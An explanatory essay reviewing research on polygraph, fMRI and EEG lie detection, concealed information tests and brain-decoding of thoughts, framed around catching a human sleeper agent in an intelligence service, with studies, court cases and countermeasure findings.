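Twenty-eight volunteers each secretly wrote down a number from 3 to 8 and kept the note in a pocket. They then had a polygraph session and an fMRI session two hours apart, in an order that varied between people. In both, they were asked about each number from 1 to 9 and denied having it, so one of their answers was a lie. Three polygraph examiners, each with at least 20 years' experience, used the polygraph charts to guess each person's number. Three brain-imaging experts who had never worked on deception did the same with the scans. The imaging experts had only 15 minutes of training, which included a picture of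 the brain regions that earlier studies had linked to lying.

A guess had a one in six chance of being right. Each polygraph examiner identified 19 or 20 of the 28 numbers, and each fMRI expert identified 24 or 25. At least two of the three polygraph examiners were right about 20 people (71%), and at least two of the three fMRI experts were right about 24 (86%). Overall, an fMRI expert was 24% more likely than a polygraph examiner to find the number.

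When a majority of each team settled on the same number, which happened for 17 people, they were always right. Langleben and his colleagues suggest that using the two methods together might reduce false accusations. But this result is less impressive than it sounds, because the polygraph team failed on eight people and the fMRI team on four, so by chance alone both would fail on only about one person. Both did fail on one person, and they picked different numbers for that person.

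The experiment also had no honest volunteers. The experts knew that everyone was hiding exactly one number, so they never had to decide whether someone was hiding anything. An intelligence service would rarely know that each of its officers was hiding one of six secrets. The paper reports an average specificity of 97% for the fMRI experts, which means that they seldom picked any particular wrong number, not that they cleared 97% of innocent people.

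The volunteers also had little to lose, which may have put the polygraph at a disadvantage, since it depends on arousal. Each had written down a number and carried it in a pocket, so the fMRI experts may have been detecting recognition of that number rather than deception, as Hakun's experiment suggests. Langleben and his colleagues accept that the brain response may not be specific to deception, but argue that the comparison between the methods is fair either way. No Lie MRI partly funded the study, though the paper states that the funders played no part in conducting or publishing it.

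The paper called for larger trials with honest participants and realistic rewards and penalties. Ten years later, the University of Oslo psychologists Rustad and Brennen reviewed two decades of research in *Castles in the Sky* (2026), published in *Applied Cognitive Psychology*, and still concluded that fMRI "is not suited for use as a lie detector". Their reasons included its current accuracy, the difficulty of using group results to judge a specific lie by a specific person, and how easily an uncooperative person can defeat the test.

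### The courts and the 'long-term lie'

American courts have also rejected fMRI lie tests. The leading case concerned Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies arranged psychiatric care for patients in nursing homes. Prosecutors accused him of billing for more expensive services than his doctors had provided. To support his claim that he had acted in good faith, he offered a scan by Steven Laken, the chief executive of Cephos.

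Judge Jane Stranch (2012) recounts in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* that Laken scanned Semrau twice, asking about a different accusation each time. The first scan indicated honesty and the second deception. Semrau had complained of tiredness, so Laken repeated the second test on another day, and it then indicated honesty. Laken reported that a finding of honesty was 100% accurate, but that a finding of deception in someone who claimed to be telling the truth was accurate only 6% of the time. He also testified that the method had "a huge false positive problem", with truthful people failing about 60 to 70% of the time.

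The trial court kept the scans out, a jury convicted Semrau of three counts of fraud, and the appeal court upheld both decisions. Among the reasons Stranch gave were that researchers had not fully examined the technology in real-world settings, that Semrau's test differed from the ones in their studies, and that the prosecution had not known about the test in advance. The result also applied only to Semrau's answers taken together, and Laken conceded that Semrau might have lied on some of the most important questions and still passed. A month before the appeal ruling, a Maryland judge had refused to admit fMRI lie evidence in a murder trial. Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* quotes the appeal court's remark that, as the science advances, a judge might one day find such evidence worth admitting.

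Laken made two other admissions that matter more for the sleeper than for Semrau. He agreed that a scan could show only whether someone believed what he was saying at the time of the test, not what he had been thinking years before. He also said there was no research on the effect of a "long-term lie", and the sleeper's cover story is a lie of that kind.

### Asking the sleeper the right question

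Suppose engineers solved these problems and built a scanner that flagged every lie and nothing else. The sleeper would still pass if nobody asked about his arrangement, but the examiner wouldn't need to know about the postcard to ask. He could say, "Does anyone outside this service expect you to do something for them in secret?" and see whether the scanner flagged the sleeper's "no".

Some loyal officers would lie in answer to that question too, perhaps to protect a friend, but the examiner could ask more. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to distinguish about a million possibilities. With a perfect lie detector, the examiner could narrow a vague suspicion down to a particular harbour. He wouldn't need to decode any thoughts, because the questions would supply the content and the scanner would only have to detect whether each answer was a lie.

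Even a modest error rate makes this method unreliable. If the scanner is right about each answer 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all twenty right only about 12% of the time. The examiner could repeat each question and take the majority verdict, which would help if the errors were random. But if the scanner is detecting effort or fear rather than lying, it is likely to make the same mistake each time, and repeating the questions gives the sleeper more practice.

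The sleeper may also find some honest answers harder to give than his lies. He has rehearsed the big lies about his loyalty until they are automatic, but he hasn't rehearsed answers to innocent questions that happen to come close to the secret. If he went to the harbour on a family holiday when he was nine, and someone asks whether he has ever been there, he might hesitate over whether it is safe to say yes. A scanner that detected mental conflict could miss his lies and flag that honest answer.

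## Tests for concealed knowledge

If the service already knows about the harbour, an examiner can use a concealed information test to find out whether the sleeper recognises it, without having to catch the sleeper in a lie. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, credits two articles by the psychologist David Lykken, from 1959 and 1960, with first drawing wide attention to the method. In the earlier experiment, some volunteers committed one or two mock crimes and others committed none. Lykken measured only skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. He identified 88% of the guilty volunteers and wrongly accused none of the innocent ones.

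In a lie test, an examiner might ask a burglary suspect whether he broke into the jewellery shop. That question is alarming whether or not he did it, so guilty and innocent suspects may react the same way. In a concealed information test, the examiner asks whether the stolen item was a watch, a ring, a necklace, a brooch or a bracelet. An innocent suspect has no reason to react more to one than to another, however nervous he is, but the burglar knows it was the watch. The examiner compares each suspect's reaction to the watch with that suspect's reactions to the other items, so the test doesn't require a bodily or brain response unique to lying.

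### The odds for an innocent officer

Suppose a defector has told the service five details of the sleeper's arrangement: the harbour on the postcard, the sleeper's code name, the city where he met his recruiter, the shop where he will leave the files, and the month of his first payment. For each detail, the examiner presents the right answer among four wrong ones. A loyal officer who can't tell which is right has a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to it. The chance that he does so all five times is

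(1/5)⁵ = 1/3,125 ≈ 0.0003

Even if the service tested 5,000 officers, it would expect to accuse only one or two loyal ones by chance. Ben-Shakhar points out that this risk depends only on the number of questions and options, so an examiner who knows enough details can make it as small as he likes.

The calculation assumes that the options are equally plausible to an innocent person, that his reactions to different questions are independent, and that no details have leaked. Equal plausibility is hard to arrange. *Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading* (Rissman and Murphy, 2024) describes a hypothetical murder with a baseball bat, in which the examiner presents the bat alongside a tyre iron, a metal candlestick and a brick. An innocent suspect might react to the bat because it is the only wooden object, or because he played baseball as a child.

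The reactions may also not be independent. A loyal officer who grew up in Lisbon might react to a Portuguese harbour, a Portuguese code name and Lisbon itself, and multiplying the three chances would count one coincidence as three. The calculation is also invalid if the details have leaked, because a loyal officer who has read all five in a newspaper may react to every one.

Protecting the innocent this well also lets many guilty people go. If the sleeper reacts most strongly to the right answer 80% of the time, he will do so on all five questions only 33% of the time. An examiner who required four out of five would catch him 74% of the time, but the chance of wrongly flagging a loyal officer would rise to about 0.7%.

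### The brain's response to a rare, meaningful item

Since the late 1980s, researchers have also run the test with EEG. They look for the P300, a positive change in voltage over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head. It occurs between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after a person sees or hears something rare and meaningful to them. The harbour should be meaningful only to someone who knows about the plan, and the examiner makes it rare by mixing it with several other harbours.

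A single P300 is hard to distinguish from the brain's other electrical activity, so the examiner shows each picture many times and averages the recordings. In the original version of the test, the examiner also tells the officer to press a special button for one picture, called the target. Everyone should produce a P300 to the target, so seeing one confirms that the officer is paying attention and the equipment is working. The officer probably recognises the sleeper's harbour if his response to it resembles his response to the target, and probably doesn't if it resembles his response to the other harbours.

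The examiner still has to decide how large a difference indicates recognition. A computer can draw one random sample from the recordings for the sleeper's harbour and another from those for the other harbours, then compare their average P300s. It repeats this 1,000 times. A common rule is to conclude that the officer recognises the sleeper's harbour if its average is larger at least 900 times.

The P300 can occur without guilty knowledge. Kraft and Giordano (2017), in *Integrating Brain Science and Law*, report criticism that many kinds of event produce it and have little in common except that they violate expectations. Researchers also disagree about why concealed details produce it. Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner (2025), in *Decoding deception with the P300*, describe two explanations, that familiar details attract attention and that suppressing what one knows takes effort, and think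 both probably contribute. An examiner can use the response without knowing which explanation is right, provided that innocent people don't find the critical item striking for some other reason.

### Looking for the details of a planned attack

Most of the early experiments tested people who had already committed a mock crime, whereas the sleeper has only a plan. In *A mock terrorism application of the P300-based concealed information test*, Meixner and Rosenfeld (2011) tested people who, like him, had only made plans. Twelve students playing terrorists read a briefing about attacking Houston in July, chose among several bombs, locations and dates, and wrote to an imaginary superior to explain their choices. This took about half an hour, and nobody told them to memorise anything. Another twelve students planned a holiday.

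All 24 then looked at lists of cities, months and types of attack while the researchers recorded their brain activity. Each list contained one correct item and five others. By combining the results from the three lists, the researchers identified all 12 planners and wrongly accused none of the holidaymakers. No single list would have been enough, because many planners showed no clear response to at least one correct item.

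Meixner and Rosenfeld also analysed the recordings as if they didn't know the plan. They assumed that the item that produced the largest P300 was the correct one, and compared it with the item that produced the second largest. This identified ten of the 12 planners, again with no false accusations, and revealed 20 of the 30 details that those ten were hiding. The result depended on choosing a suitable cut-off after seeing the data. The two planners this method missed had lower scores than one of the holidaymakers, so no cut-off would have separated the groups perfectly.

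Later experiments have had mixed results. *P300-Based Memory Detection Applied to a Mock Terrorism Scenario* (2026) tested 41 undergraduates with pictures of an accomplice's face, the scene of the attack and the mock explosive device. The AUC ranged from 63% to 94%, depending on the picture. A method based on eye movements did better. In *Concealed information revealed by involuntary eye movements on the fringe of awareness*, volunteers chose a person as their "terror target" and spent about 20 minutes learning about that person. They then watched faces, names and places flash past almost too quickly to see, while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers identified every volunteer's target.

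Real plotters may be easier to detect than students, because they spend longer thinking about their plans. Ben-Shakhar reports that in skin-conductance experiments, people with an incentive or instructions to avoid detection were easier to detect than people with neither. He also cites an experiment in which skin conductance revealed planned crimes about as well as completed ones.

### Laboratory accuracy with skin, EEG and fMRI

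*The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests* (Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues, 2019) converted the results of a 2014 meta-analysis into AUCs, which averaged about 86% for skin conductance and 91% for the P300.

Knappe and colleagues' newer meta-analysis of 54 P300 experiments is less favourable. On average, the mean responses of guilty and innocent participants differed by 1.59 standard deviations, an effect size equivalent to an AUC of about 87%. They estimate that the true effect size in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.31 to 2.87 (an AUC of about 59% to 98%). They also excluded experiments in which innocent participants knew details of the crime, so their average doesn't account for leaks.

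Far fewer researchers have tested whether fMRI can identify individuals with concealed knowledge. Ben-Shakhar gives averages of 86% sensitivity and 92% specificity, and says EEG and combinations of bodily measures do about as well. Because fMRI is much more complicated to use, he doubts it has much practical value in the field.

Behaviour alone can also reveal concealed knowledge. People who know the secret tend to respond more slowly to the correct item, and in one experiment Ben-Shakhar cites, response times and errors identified these people slightly more accurately than brain responses did. In another test, the examiner asks a suspect who denies any knowledge to guess the answers. Someone who doesn't know them will be right about as often as chance predicts, but people who do know them find it hard to guess at random. Early results suggest that combining this test with bodily measures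 improves accuracy.

The P300 results would be more convincing if more laboratories had produced them. Peter Rosenfeld's group at Northwestern University conducted 80% of the P300 studies in the 2014 meta-analysis. Lawrence Farwell, who sells a version of the test called "brain fingerprinting", has never published a case in which it gave a wrong result. According to Rissman and Murphy, critics say he hasn't described his analysis fully enough for anyone else to repeat it.

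### People who try to beat the test

A sleeper has good reason to use countermeasures. *Lying in the scanner* (Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2011) tested them against fMRI, with participants concealing their own date of birth. The researchers detected the concealed knowledge in every participant when no countermeasures were used, but in only 33% when participants used countermeasures they had practised.

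Hsu and colleagues tested purely mental countermeasures, which an observer can't see. They scanned 20 people taking the test three times each: before they knew the secret number, while hiding it, and while hiding it with countermeasures. A program that used seven brain regions chosen from the earlier study could distinguish hiding the number from not knowing it with an AUC of 85%. Countermeasures reduced this to 63%, which was not significantly better than guessing. A program that used more than 26,000 voxels from across the brain scored 80% without countermeasures and 79% with them.

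Whole-brain analysis may be less resistant to countermeasures than those results suggest, because the programs had learned from examples of people using them. An examiner might have only examples of people who weren't. When Hsu and colleagues trained a whole-brain program only on people who weren't using countermeasures, countermeasures reduced its AUC from 79% to 73%. An examiner who accepted false alarms for 20% of people without the knowledge would catch 42% of people with it who used countermeasures, compared with 65% of those who didn't. The fall in AUC was not statistically significant, but with only 20 people, even a substantial loss of accuracy might not be.

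EEG researchers have tried to make the test harder to beat. In 2008, Rosenfeld and his colleagues introduced the "complex trial protocol", in which the participant first sees either the critical item or an irrelevant one and simply acknowledges it. A second or two later, he sees a string of digits and decides whether it is the target. Separating the two tasks leaves more of his attention for the first item and produces a larger P300 if he recognises it. Rosenfeld's group reported sensitivity and specificity above 90% even against countermeasures, although sensitivity was just over 80% against a more sophisticated countermeasure.

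An independent group largely confirmed that the protocol works but found it somewhat vulnerable to countermeasures. In that group's data, the AUC fell from 98% to 93 or 94% when participants used them, according to figures in Knappe and colleagues' review. Across all 54 experiments, countermeasures greatly reduced the effect in the older version of the test, but the newer protocol offset most of the loss. In the 2026 mock-terrorism study, participants who tried to beat the test produced slightly larger P300s than those who didn't.

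Researchers may also be able to detect countermeasures. *P900* (Meixner, Labkovsky and colleagues, 2013) describes a later brain response that could help show when someone is using them. An examiner who saw it together with a P300 might conclude that the officer recognised the harbour and was trying to hide it. Using countermeasures could therefore expose a sleeper, but a frightened loyal officer might also use them to make sure he passed.

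### Innocent people who know the secret

A loyal officer who has read the defector's report would also recognise the harbour. Rissman and Murphy describe a 2015 fMRI experiment by Judith Peth and her colleagues that addresses this problem. One group planned to steal money and a compact disc but did not do it, another planned and carried out the theft, and a third learned half of the details in an innocent setting. A program could reliably detect whether a person knew the details of the crime, but could not reliably identify which group that person was in.

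An EEG experiment had a similar result. The responses of participants who were told to steal a ring but did not go through with it were almost indistinguishable from those of participants who had taken it.

Waiting before testing may help, because innocent people tend to forget the details sooner. In two experiments that Ben-Shakhar describes, informed innocent people looked like guilty ones when tested immediately, but reacted less strongly than guilty ones after a delay of a week or two. A delay would be little help to an innocent counter-intelligence officer who works with the file every day and so keeps seeing the details.

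The examiner could instead show each officer the questions in advance and ask which details he already knew. One study found that this didn't make the test less accurate. The loyal officer could explain that he had read about the harbour at work. But a sleeper with access to the same file could give the same explanation, and the examiner would have to drop the question for both.

Guilty people can also fail to react because they never noticed the detail or have forgotten it. A burglar who sweeps jewellery into a bag in the dark may not recognise the necklace. People remember central details, such as the weapon, better than peripheral ones, such as a picture on the wall. The sleeper is unlikely to forget the harbour, because his plan depends on recognising it, but he may have forgotten which month the first payment arrived.

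The brain response seems to track whether a person thinks he recognises something, which can differ from whether he has encountered it. In a 2010 experiment, Rissman and his colleagues showed volunteers 200 faces, then scanned them about an hour later while they looked at those faces and 200 new ones. A decoder was 83% accurate at distinguishing faces they correctly recognised from faces they correctly identified as new. But when volunteers said a face was unfamiliar, the decoder did no better than chance at telling whether they had seen it before. It was only 59% accurate at distinguishing faces they correctly recognised from new faces they mistakenly thought they had seen. An innocent man who has come to believe a false story about his past could therefore appear in a scan to remember it.

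### Police stations and courtrooms

Japan is the only country whose police routinely use the concealed information test. Ben-Shakhar says that they give about 5,000 tests a year and that Japanese criminal courts have accepted the results as evidence. The police usually ask five questions, repeat each one five times and measure four bodily responses. They keep the test separate from the rest of the investigation and do not use it to extract confessions. Their routine method does not use EEG or fMRI, so the largest practical record of concealed knowledge tests comes from bodily responses rather than brain scans.

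When Ben-Shakhar wrote his review, the only published studies of accuracy in real cases came from Israel. In two studies of police investigations there, the test wrongly flagged 2% and 5% of innocent suspects, about as few as in the laboratory. But it missed 42% of guilty suspects in the first study and 20% in the second. The police had asked only about two questions on average, well below the recommended number, and had given the test straight after another polygraph test, which may have dulled the suspects' reactions. Five questions might have produced better results, but investigators can't always find five suitable details. One researcher estimated that the FBI could have used the method in only about 13% of the cases in which it had used a polygraph.

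American courts have seldom considered brain-based versions of the test. In 2001 Terry Harrington, who had been convicted of murder 23 years earlier, used results from Farwell's test to challenge his conviction. They supposedly showed that he had no memory of important features of the crime but did remember details of his alibi. An Iowa judge ruled the evidence admissible. A higher court later freed Harrington without relying on it, after a key witness had withdrawn his testimony. Even a well-run test would have been weak evidence of his innocence, because a guilty man might have forgotten many details in 23 years.

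Indian investigators have used an EEG method called brain electrical oscillation signature profiling in hundreds of cases. The suspect listens in silence to short sentences about the crime and his own life. A program then looks for a sequence of brain responses that supposedly reveals whether he has experienced the events himself. If this worked reliably, it could distinguish a sleeper agent from a loyal officer who had only read the agent's file. Rissman and Murphy say that outside researchers can't assess the claim because the developers have not published enough about their methods.

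In 2008 an Indian judge appeared to rely heavily on this test when he found a defendant guilty of murder, though a higher court soon overturned the verdict. In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), India's Supreme Court held that investigators may not force anyone to take such a test or a polygraph, because this violates the constitutional rights to personal liberty and against self-incrimination. People may still volunteer. The results themselves are not admissible as evidence, but a court may admit something, such as a weapon, that the police discover with the help of a voluntary test. Rissman and Murphy wrote in 2024 that Indian investigators still seemed to be using brain profiling, but to guide their inquiries rather than to prove guilt in court.

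### When the examiner does not know the secret

A service that has never heard of the harbour has no reason to include it in a set of pictures. Rosenfeld told Time magazine that "the test has limited application" and that anti-terrorism investigators would need intelligence about a plot before using it.

Examiners may need only partial knowledge of a crime to use the test. Japanese police sometimes use a "searching" version to find information they don't have, such as where a suspect hid a weapon. They present several possible places and see which one produces the strongest reaction. *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus* (Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 81 people watched a dot move across a map. Those who knew the location of a planned attack breathed less and sweated more as the dot passed that location, while those who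 didn't know it did not react this way.

An examiner could also search in stages, starting with large regions and dividing the most promising one into smaller areas. With six options at each stage, three stages could pick out one of 216 places. When Meixner and Rosenfeld analysed their data without using the correct answers, they clearly identified 21 of 36 details, or 58%. If each stage succeeded at that rate, all three would succeed only about 20% of the time. Meixner and Rosenfeld warn that a single mistake would send the examiner to the wrong area.

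Testing several members of a group can make the search easier. Researchers who reanalysed data from earlier experiments could usually identify the correct details by looking for items that several people reacted to. The method needed at least two people who knew the secret, and preferably five or more. It might work on a terrorist cell whose members share a plan, but not on sleeper agents who work alone.

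Once the defector has supplied the details, the service could use them to narrow down its suspects. It would still need to find out how each officer who reacted learned the details, and what he now intends to do.

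## Decoding particular thoughts and intentions

An officer who recognises the harbour may be the sleeper, or he may have read the sleeper's file. A scan could distinguish these cases if it showed what the officer thinks and plans. Neuroscientists have worked on decoding thoughts and intentions for about twenty years, first with choices between two fixed options and later with whole sentences.

### Thinking "yes" and answering "no"

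Someone who lies in answer to a question usually thinks of the true answer first. In *Using fMRI to decode true thoughts independent of intention to conceal*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2014) tried to decode that true answer and ignore the lie. In each trial, a cue told the volunteer whether to answer honestly or dishonestly, and then a general-knowledge question appeared for four seconds. Yang, Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues, in *Decoding subjectively correct "Yes/No" thoughts in the human brain*, give the example "Is the Statue of Liberty in Beijing?" After a delay, the volunteer pressed a button for yes or no.

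The researchers first scanned ten people to find regions where "yes" and "no" thoughts produced different patterns. They then scanned six people in a more powerful scanner and trained a separate decoder for each person. In this second experiment, they randomly varied which button meant "yes" so that nobody could prepare a finger movement while thinking of the answer.

In the left middle frontal gyrus, towards the front of the brain, the decoders' median accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was still 78.5% when the researchers trained the decoders only on honest trials and tested them on dishonest ones. Lying made more difference in the right superior temporal gyrus, where accuracy fell from 82.5% to 66%.

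These figures come from averaging 18 trials. If the pattern for "yes" is the same each time and the noise is random, averaging *n* trials preserves the pattern and divides the noise by √*n*, so 18 trials reduce the noise to less than a quarter. Averaging also improved the lie decoder that Lee and colleagues tested, but they had to know which answers were lies before they could average them. Here an examiner could repeat one question 18 times, because the true answer would be the same each time. Yang, Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues (2013) report in *Decoding Subjective “Yes/No” Thoughts using fMRI* that dishonest trials became steadily easier to decode with more averaging in all but one of the six volunteers.

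An examiner might find this method more useful than a lie detector. He could train the decoder on the sleeper's answers to harmless questions, which the sleeper has no obvious reason to answer falsely, and then ask the sleeper whether anyone outside the service expects something from him. A suspicious sleeper might spoil the training by thinking "no" whenever the answer was yes. The experiment also doesn't show whether a decoder trained on trivia would work on a dangerous secret, since the volunteers lied, as instructed, about facts that everyone knows.

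Even if it worked, errors would build up over twenty questions, as they would with a lie detector. Each trial took about 16 seconds, so asking all twenty questions 18 times each would also take about an hour and a half.

### Belief and disbelief

Other researchers have looked for a general difference between accepting a statement and rejecting it. In 2008, Sam Harris, Sameer Sheth and Mark Cohen scanned 14 adults as they judged statements true, false or undecidable, on subjects from arithmetic to religion. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, was more active when people judged a statement true than when they judged one false. A year later, Harris and his colleagues found the same difference in committed Christians and in nonbelievers, for both religious and ordinary statements.

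If the brain responds in the same way whenever someone accepts a statement, whatever the topic, an examiner could read out statements and see which ones an officer accepts. In a 2011 study by Pamela Douglas and her colleagues, the best of six programs distinguished belief from disbelief with 92% accuracy. But the volunteers reported their judgements by pressing buttons, and a program can learn to recognise finger movements, which is why Yang's group shuffled their buttons. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex also responds to things people value, such as food and money, so activity there could mean that an officer likes an idea rather than believes it.

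### Adding or subtracting

A service also wants to know what its officers are going to do. In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007) scanned eight people who privately chose whether to add or subtract two numbers, then kept that choice in mind for 2.7 to 10.8 seconds before the numbers appeared. Two seconds later, a screen showed the sum, the difference and two wrong answers in random positions, and the answer they picked revealed which operation they had chosen.

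A decoder was 71% accurate at identifying which calculation a volunteer had chosen, using activity in the medial prefrontal cortex during the delay. Guessing would be 50% accurate. This region gave the best result in a search of the brain, so the true figure may be a little lower. The region was equally active for both choices, and only the fine pattern of activity differed. Once the volunteers started calculating, the decoder could no longer identify their choice from this region, but it could from one further back.

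The Max Planck Society's *Revealing secret intentions in the brain* (2007) said that nobody had previously been able to read from brain activity how a person had decided to act. It suggested that scanners might one day detect an intention to reply to an email.

Choosing a sum differs greatly from planning a betrayal. The volunteers picked from two options that the researchers had written, but nobody could give a decoder a list of everything an officer might be planning. The volunteers were also actively preparing, because the numbers might appear at any moment, while the sleeper has nothing to prepare for until the postcard comes. The researchers got their labels because each volunteer made many choices and revealed every one within seconds, but the sleeper made his choice once and will reveal it only by copying the files.

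The experiment cannot show what brain activity accompanies holding an intention for long. Volunteers switched between adding and subtracting so often that Haynes and colleagues could not separate the activity of maintaining an intention from that of switching to it.

A decoder may also fail in a new setting. *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* (2023) reports that a decoder could identify an intention when people had a different reason for it, but not when they were in a different context. The statistical evidence that the contexts shared no pattern was only weak to moderate, so a larger experiment might find one. If the result holds, a decoder trained on an officer's intentions in a laboratory game might fail to identify them in the archive where he works.

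### Sentences from a scanner

A decoder that chooses between two options can't reveal a plan the examiner hasn't thought of, but one that produces sentences might. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and their colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published such a decoder. To train it, three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, according to *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), a summary by the US National Institutes of Health.

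The decoder uses a language model to propose ways to continue a text. A second model, trained on the participant's scans, predicts the brain activity each continuation would produce. The decoder keeps the continuations whose predicted activity best matches the real scan, then repeats these steps for the next few words.

When the three people heard new stories, the decoder got some phrases right but more often produced only the gist. When one of them heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", it produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". That is impressive, but the decoder replaced "I" with "she". A service reading an officer's thoughts about copied files would need to know whether he was thinking of himself or of someone he suspected.

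The volunteers also imagined telling one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify the story from the decoder's output. This is closer to reading a private thought, though the volunteers had agreed to think of a story the researchers already knew.

Tang and his colleagues then tested whether decoding worked without cooperation. A decoder trained on one person failed on another, so a reluctant officer could prevent decoding by refusing to sit through the training. Volunteers could also block decoders trained on them by naming and imagining animals while a story played, or by silently telling themselves a different story. The decoder then could not reproduce the story they were hearing.

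Long training has since become less of an obstacle. In *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, Tang and Huth (2024) trained decoders on some people and transferred them to someone else by aligning their brain responses. In the journal version, *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2025), silent films were enough for the alignment, so the new person didn't have to listen to stories. The university put the time needed at about an hour. An officer might agree to watch films for an hour without knowing what the recordings were for, but he could still try to disrupt the decoding by thinking about animals when the questions began.

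In November 2025 Tomoyasu Horikawa, of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, published a method called mind captioning, which describes scenes instead of reproducing speech. Six people watched about 2,000 short videos in a scanner, and a decoder learned to predict numerical summaries of the videos' captions from their brain activity. To caption a new scan, the program starts with a rough phrase and keeps changing words to bring the phrase's summary closer to the one decoded from the brain. For a video of someone leaping at a waterfall, it produced "a person jumps over a deep water fall on a mountain ridge".

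These captions identified the right video from 100 candidates about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. When volunteers only remembered a video, the best results were around 40%. The method worked even without data from the brain's main language areas, so it might detect a sleeper's mental picture of the harbour as well as a plan he had put into words.

### Silent speech from implants

The most detailed readings come from electrodes inside the brain, which surgeons have implanted in a few people with paralysis to help them communicate. In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, Wandelt and colleagues (2024) had two people silently say one of eight words, six real and two invented. Their decoder identified the word 79% of the time in one person and 23% in the other, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

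In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) recorded from the motor cortex, which controls movement, in four people who could speak little or not at all. Imagining a word produced a weaker version of the activity that came with trying to say it aloud. Three of the four tested a decoder that turned whole imagined sentences into text in real time.

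The usual score for such systems is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the three people's error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two of them also used a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates between 26% and 54%. At the lower end of that range, many sentences would be understandable.

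In those tests, people imagined sentences the researchers had given them. Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that they had not asked for. Two people counted coloured shapes on a screen without being told how, and the numbers the decoder produced tended to rise during the count. This is good evidence that implants can pick up private thoughts, at least when a task leads people to think in words.

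In another test, one woman memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could decode the directions above chance while she waited to move, apparently because she was repeating them to herself. They could not do so when she memorised the same kind of movements as a line drawing. She intended to make similar movements in both cases, but the electrodes revealed her intention only when she had put it into words. The same implant might not detect the intention of a sleeper who pictures the harbour without describing it to himself.

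Free thought was harder to decode. The decoder produced more words when the researchers asked people to think about something, such as a favourite film quotation, than when people tried to clear their minds, but the sentences were mostly gibberish. The researchers did not publish the sentences because they couldn't tell whether the occasional plausible phrase matched what the person had been thinking.

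They also built safeguards for private thoughts. One kept the decoder off until the user silently said a keyword. In a test with one person, the decoder correctly recognised whether the keyword had been said 98.75% of the time. An interrogator could leave out this safeguard but would still need a neurosurgeon and a patient willing to practise.

### Silent speech without surgery

*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) argues that the implant results have shown that inner speech can be decoded, and that the open question is whether EEG can do it well enough to be useful. Decoding from outside the head has improved with more data. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) used recordings from 723 people who read or heard a total of five million words. They decoded individual words better from magnetoencephalography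 (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, than from EEG. But the participants were reading or listening, so the researchers always knew which word was in their minds and when.

Imagined words have no such fixed timing. *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping* (2026) describes a way round this. The researchers trained one program to recognise heard words from brain activity, and another to convert the brain activity of imagining a word into that of hearing it. Together, the programs identified imagined words better than chance in people who had contributed no training data. An uncooperative officer would also have contributed none, but better-than-chance accuracy may still be much too low to use against him.

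EEG results for inner speech are harder to trust. According to *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora Under a Fixed Architecture* (November 2026), nobody had previously reported testing the same deep-learning design on more than one collection of inner-speech recordings. A program that succeeds on one collection may have learned something peculiar to it, such as the order in which the words appeared.

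### Five criteria

Mecacci and Haselager propose five criteria for judging how far a method threatens mental privacy. The same criteria help in judging how useful the method would be to a spy-catcher. Accuracy is how often the method identifies the right mental state. Reliability is how consistent its results are over time and across people. Informativity is how relevant the results are to the question at hand. Concealability is how far someone could use the method without the subject knowing, and enforceability is how far they could use it against his will.

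| Experiment | Accuracy | Reliability | Informativity | Concealability | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues (2007) | 71% at best; guessing gives 50% | Eight people | Add or subtract | Low: needs a scanner | Low: people must prepare a choice |
| Yang and colleagues (2014) | 78.5% on dishonest trials in the best region; guessing gives 50% | Six people, with one partial exception | Yes or no to any question | Low: needs a scanner | Unknown: volunteers lied but did not resist |
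| Tang and colleagues (2023) | Often the gist, seldom the exact words | Three people; later work transferred decoders to others | Open-ended text | Low: needs a scanner | Low: thinking of animals defeats it |
| Horikawa (2025) | About 50% for watched videos; guessing gives 1% | Six people; recall varied widely | Descriptions of scenes | Low: needs a scanner | Unknown: volunteers cooperated |
| Kunz and colleagues (2025) | 26–54% of words wrong with the large vocabulary | Two people with that vocabulary | Imagined sentences | Low: needs surgery, but can pick up unintended counting | Low: free thought gave mostly gibberish |

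The later methods are much more informative than the early ones, but they are no easier to use on someone who resists. Mecacci and Haselager point out that a subject who ruins a scan by moving is fairly easy to catch, because his recording contains far more noise than other people's. One who lets his mind wander is harder to catch, and even shifts of attention can change how the brain represents things.

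Companies already sell cheap EEG headsets for gaming, and someone could secretly misuse the recordings to collect personal information. But Mecacci and Haselager observe that decoding generally gets harder the less a person is concentrating on a single known task. An officer who doesn't know that anyone is reading his brain has no reason to resist, but he has no reason to think about the harbour either.

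### When the sleeper is thinking about something else

Every decoder described so far reads occurrent thoughts, the ones a person is having during the scan. The volunteers were thinking of a sum, a story or a sentence because the researchers had asked them to, or had given them a task that required it. The sleeper's allegiance is a standing state, which he keeps even when he isn't thinking about it, so even a perfect decoder of occurrent thoughts could record him all afternoon without detecting any thought of treason.

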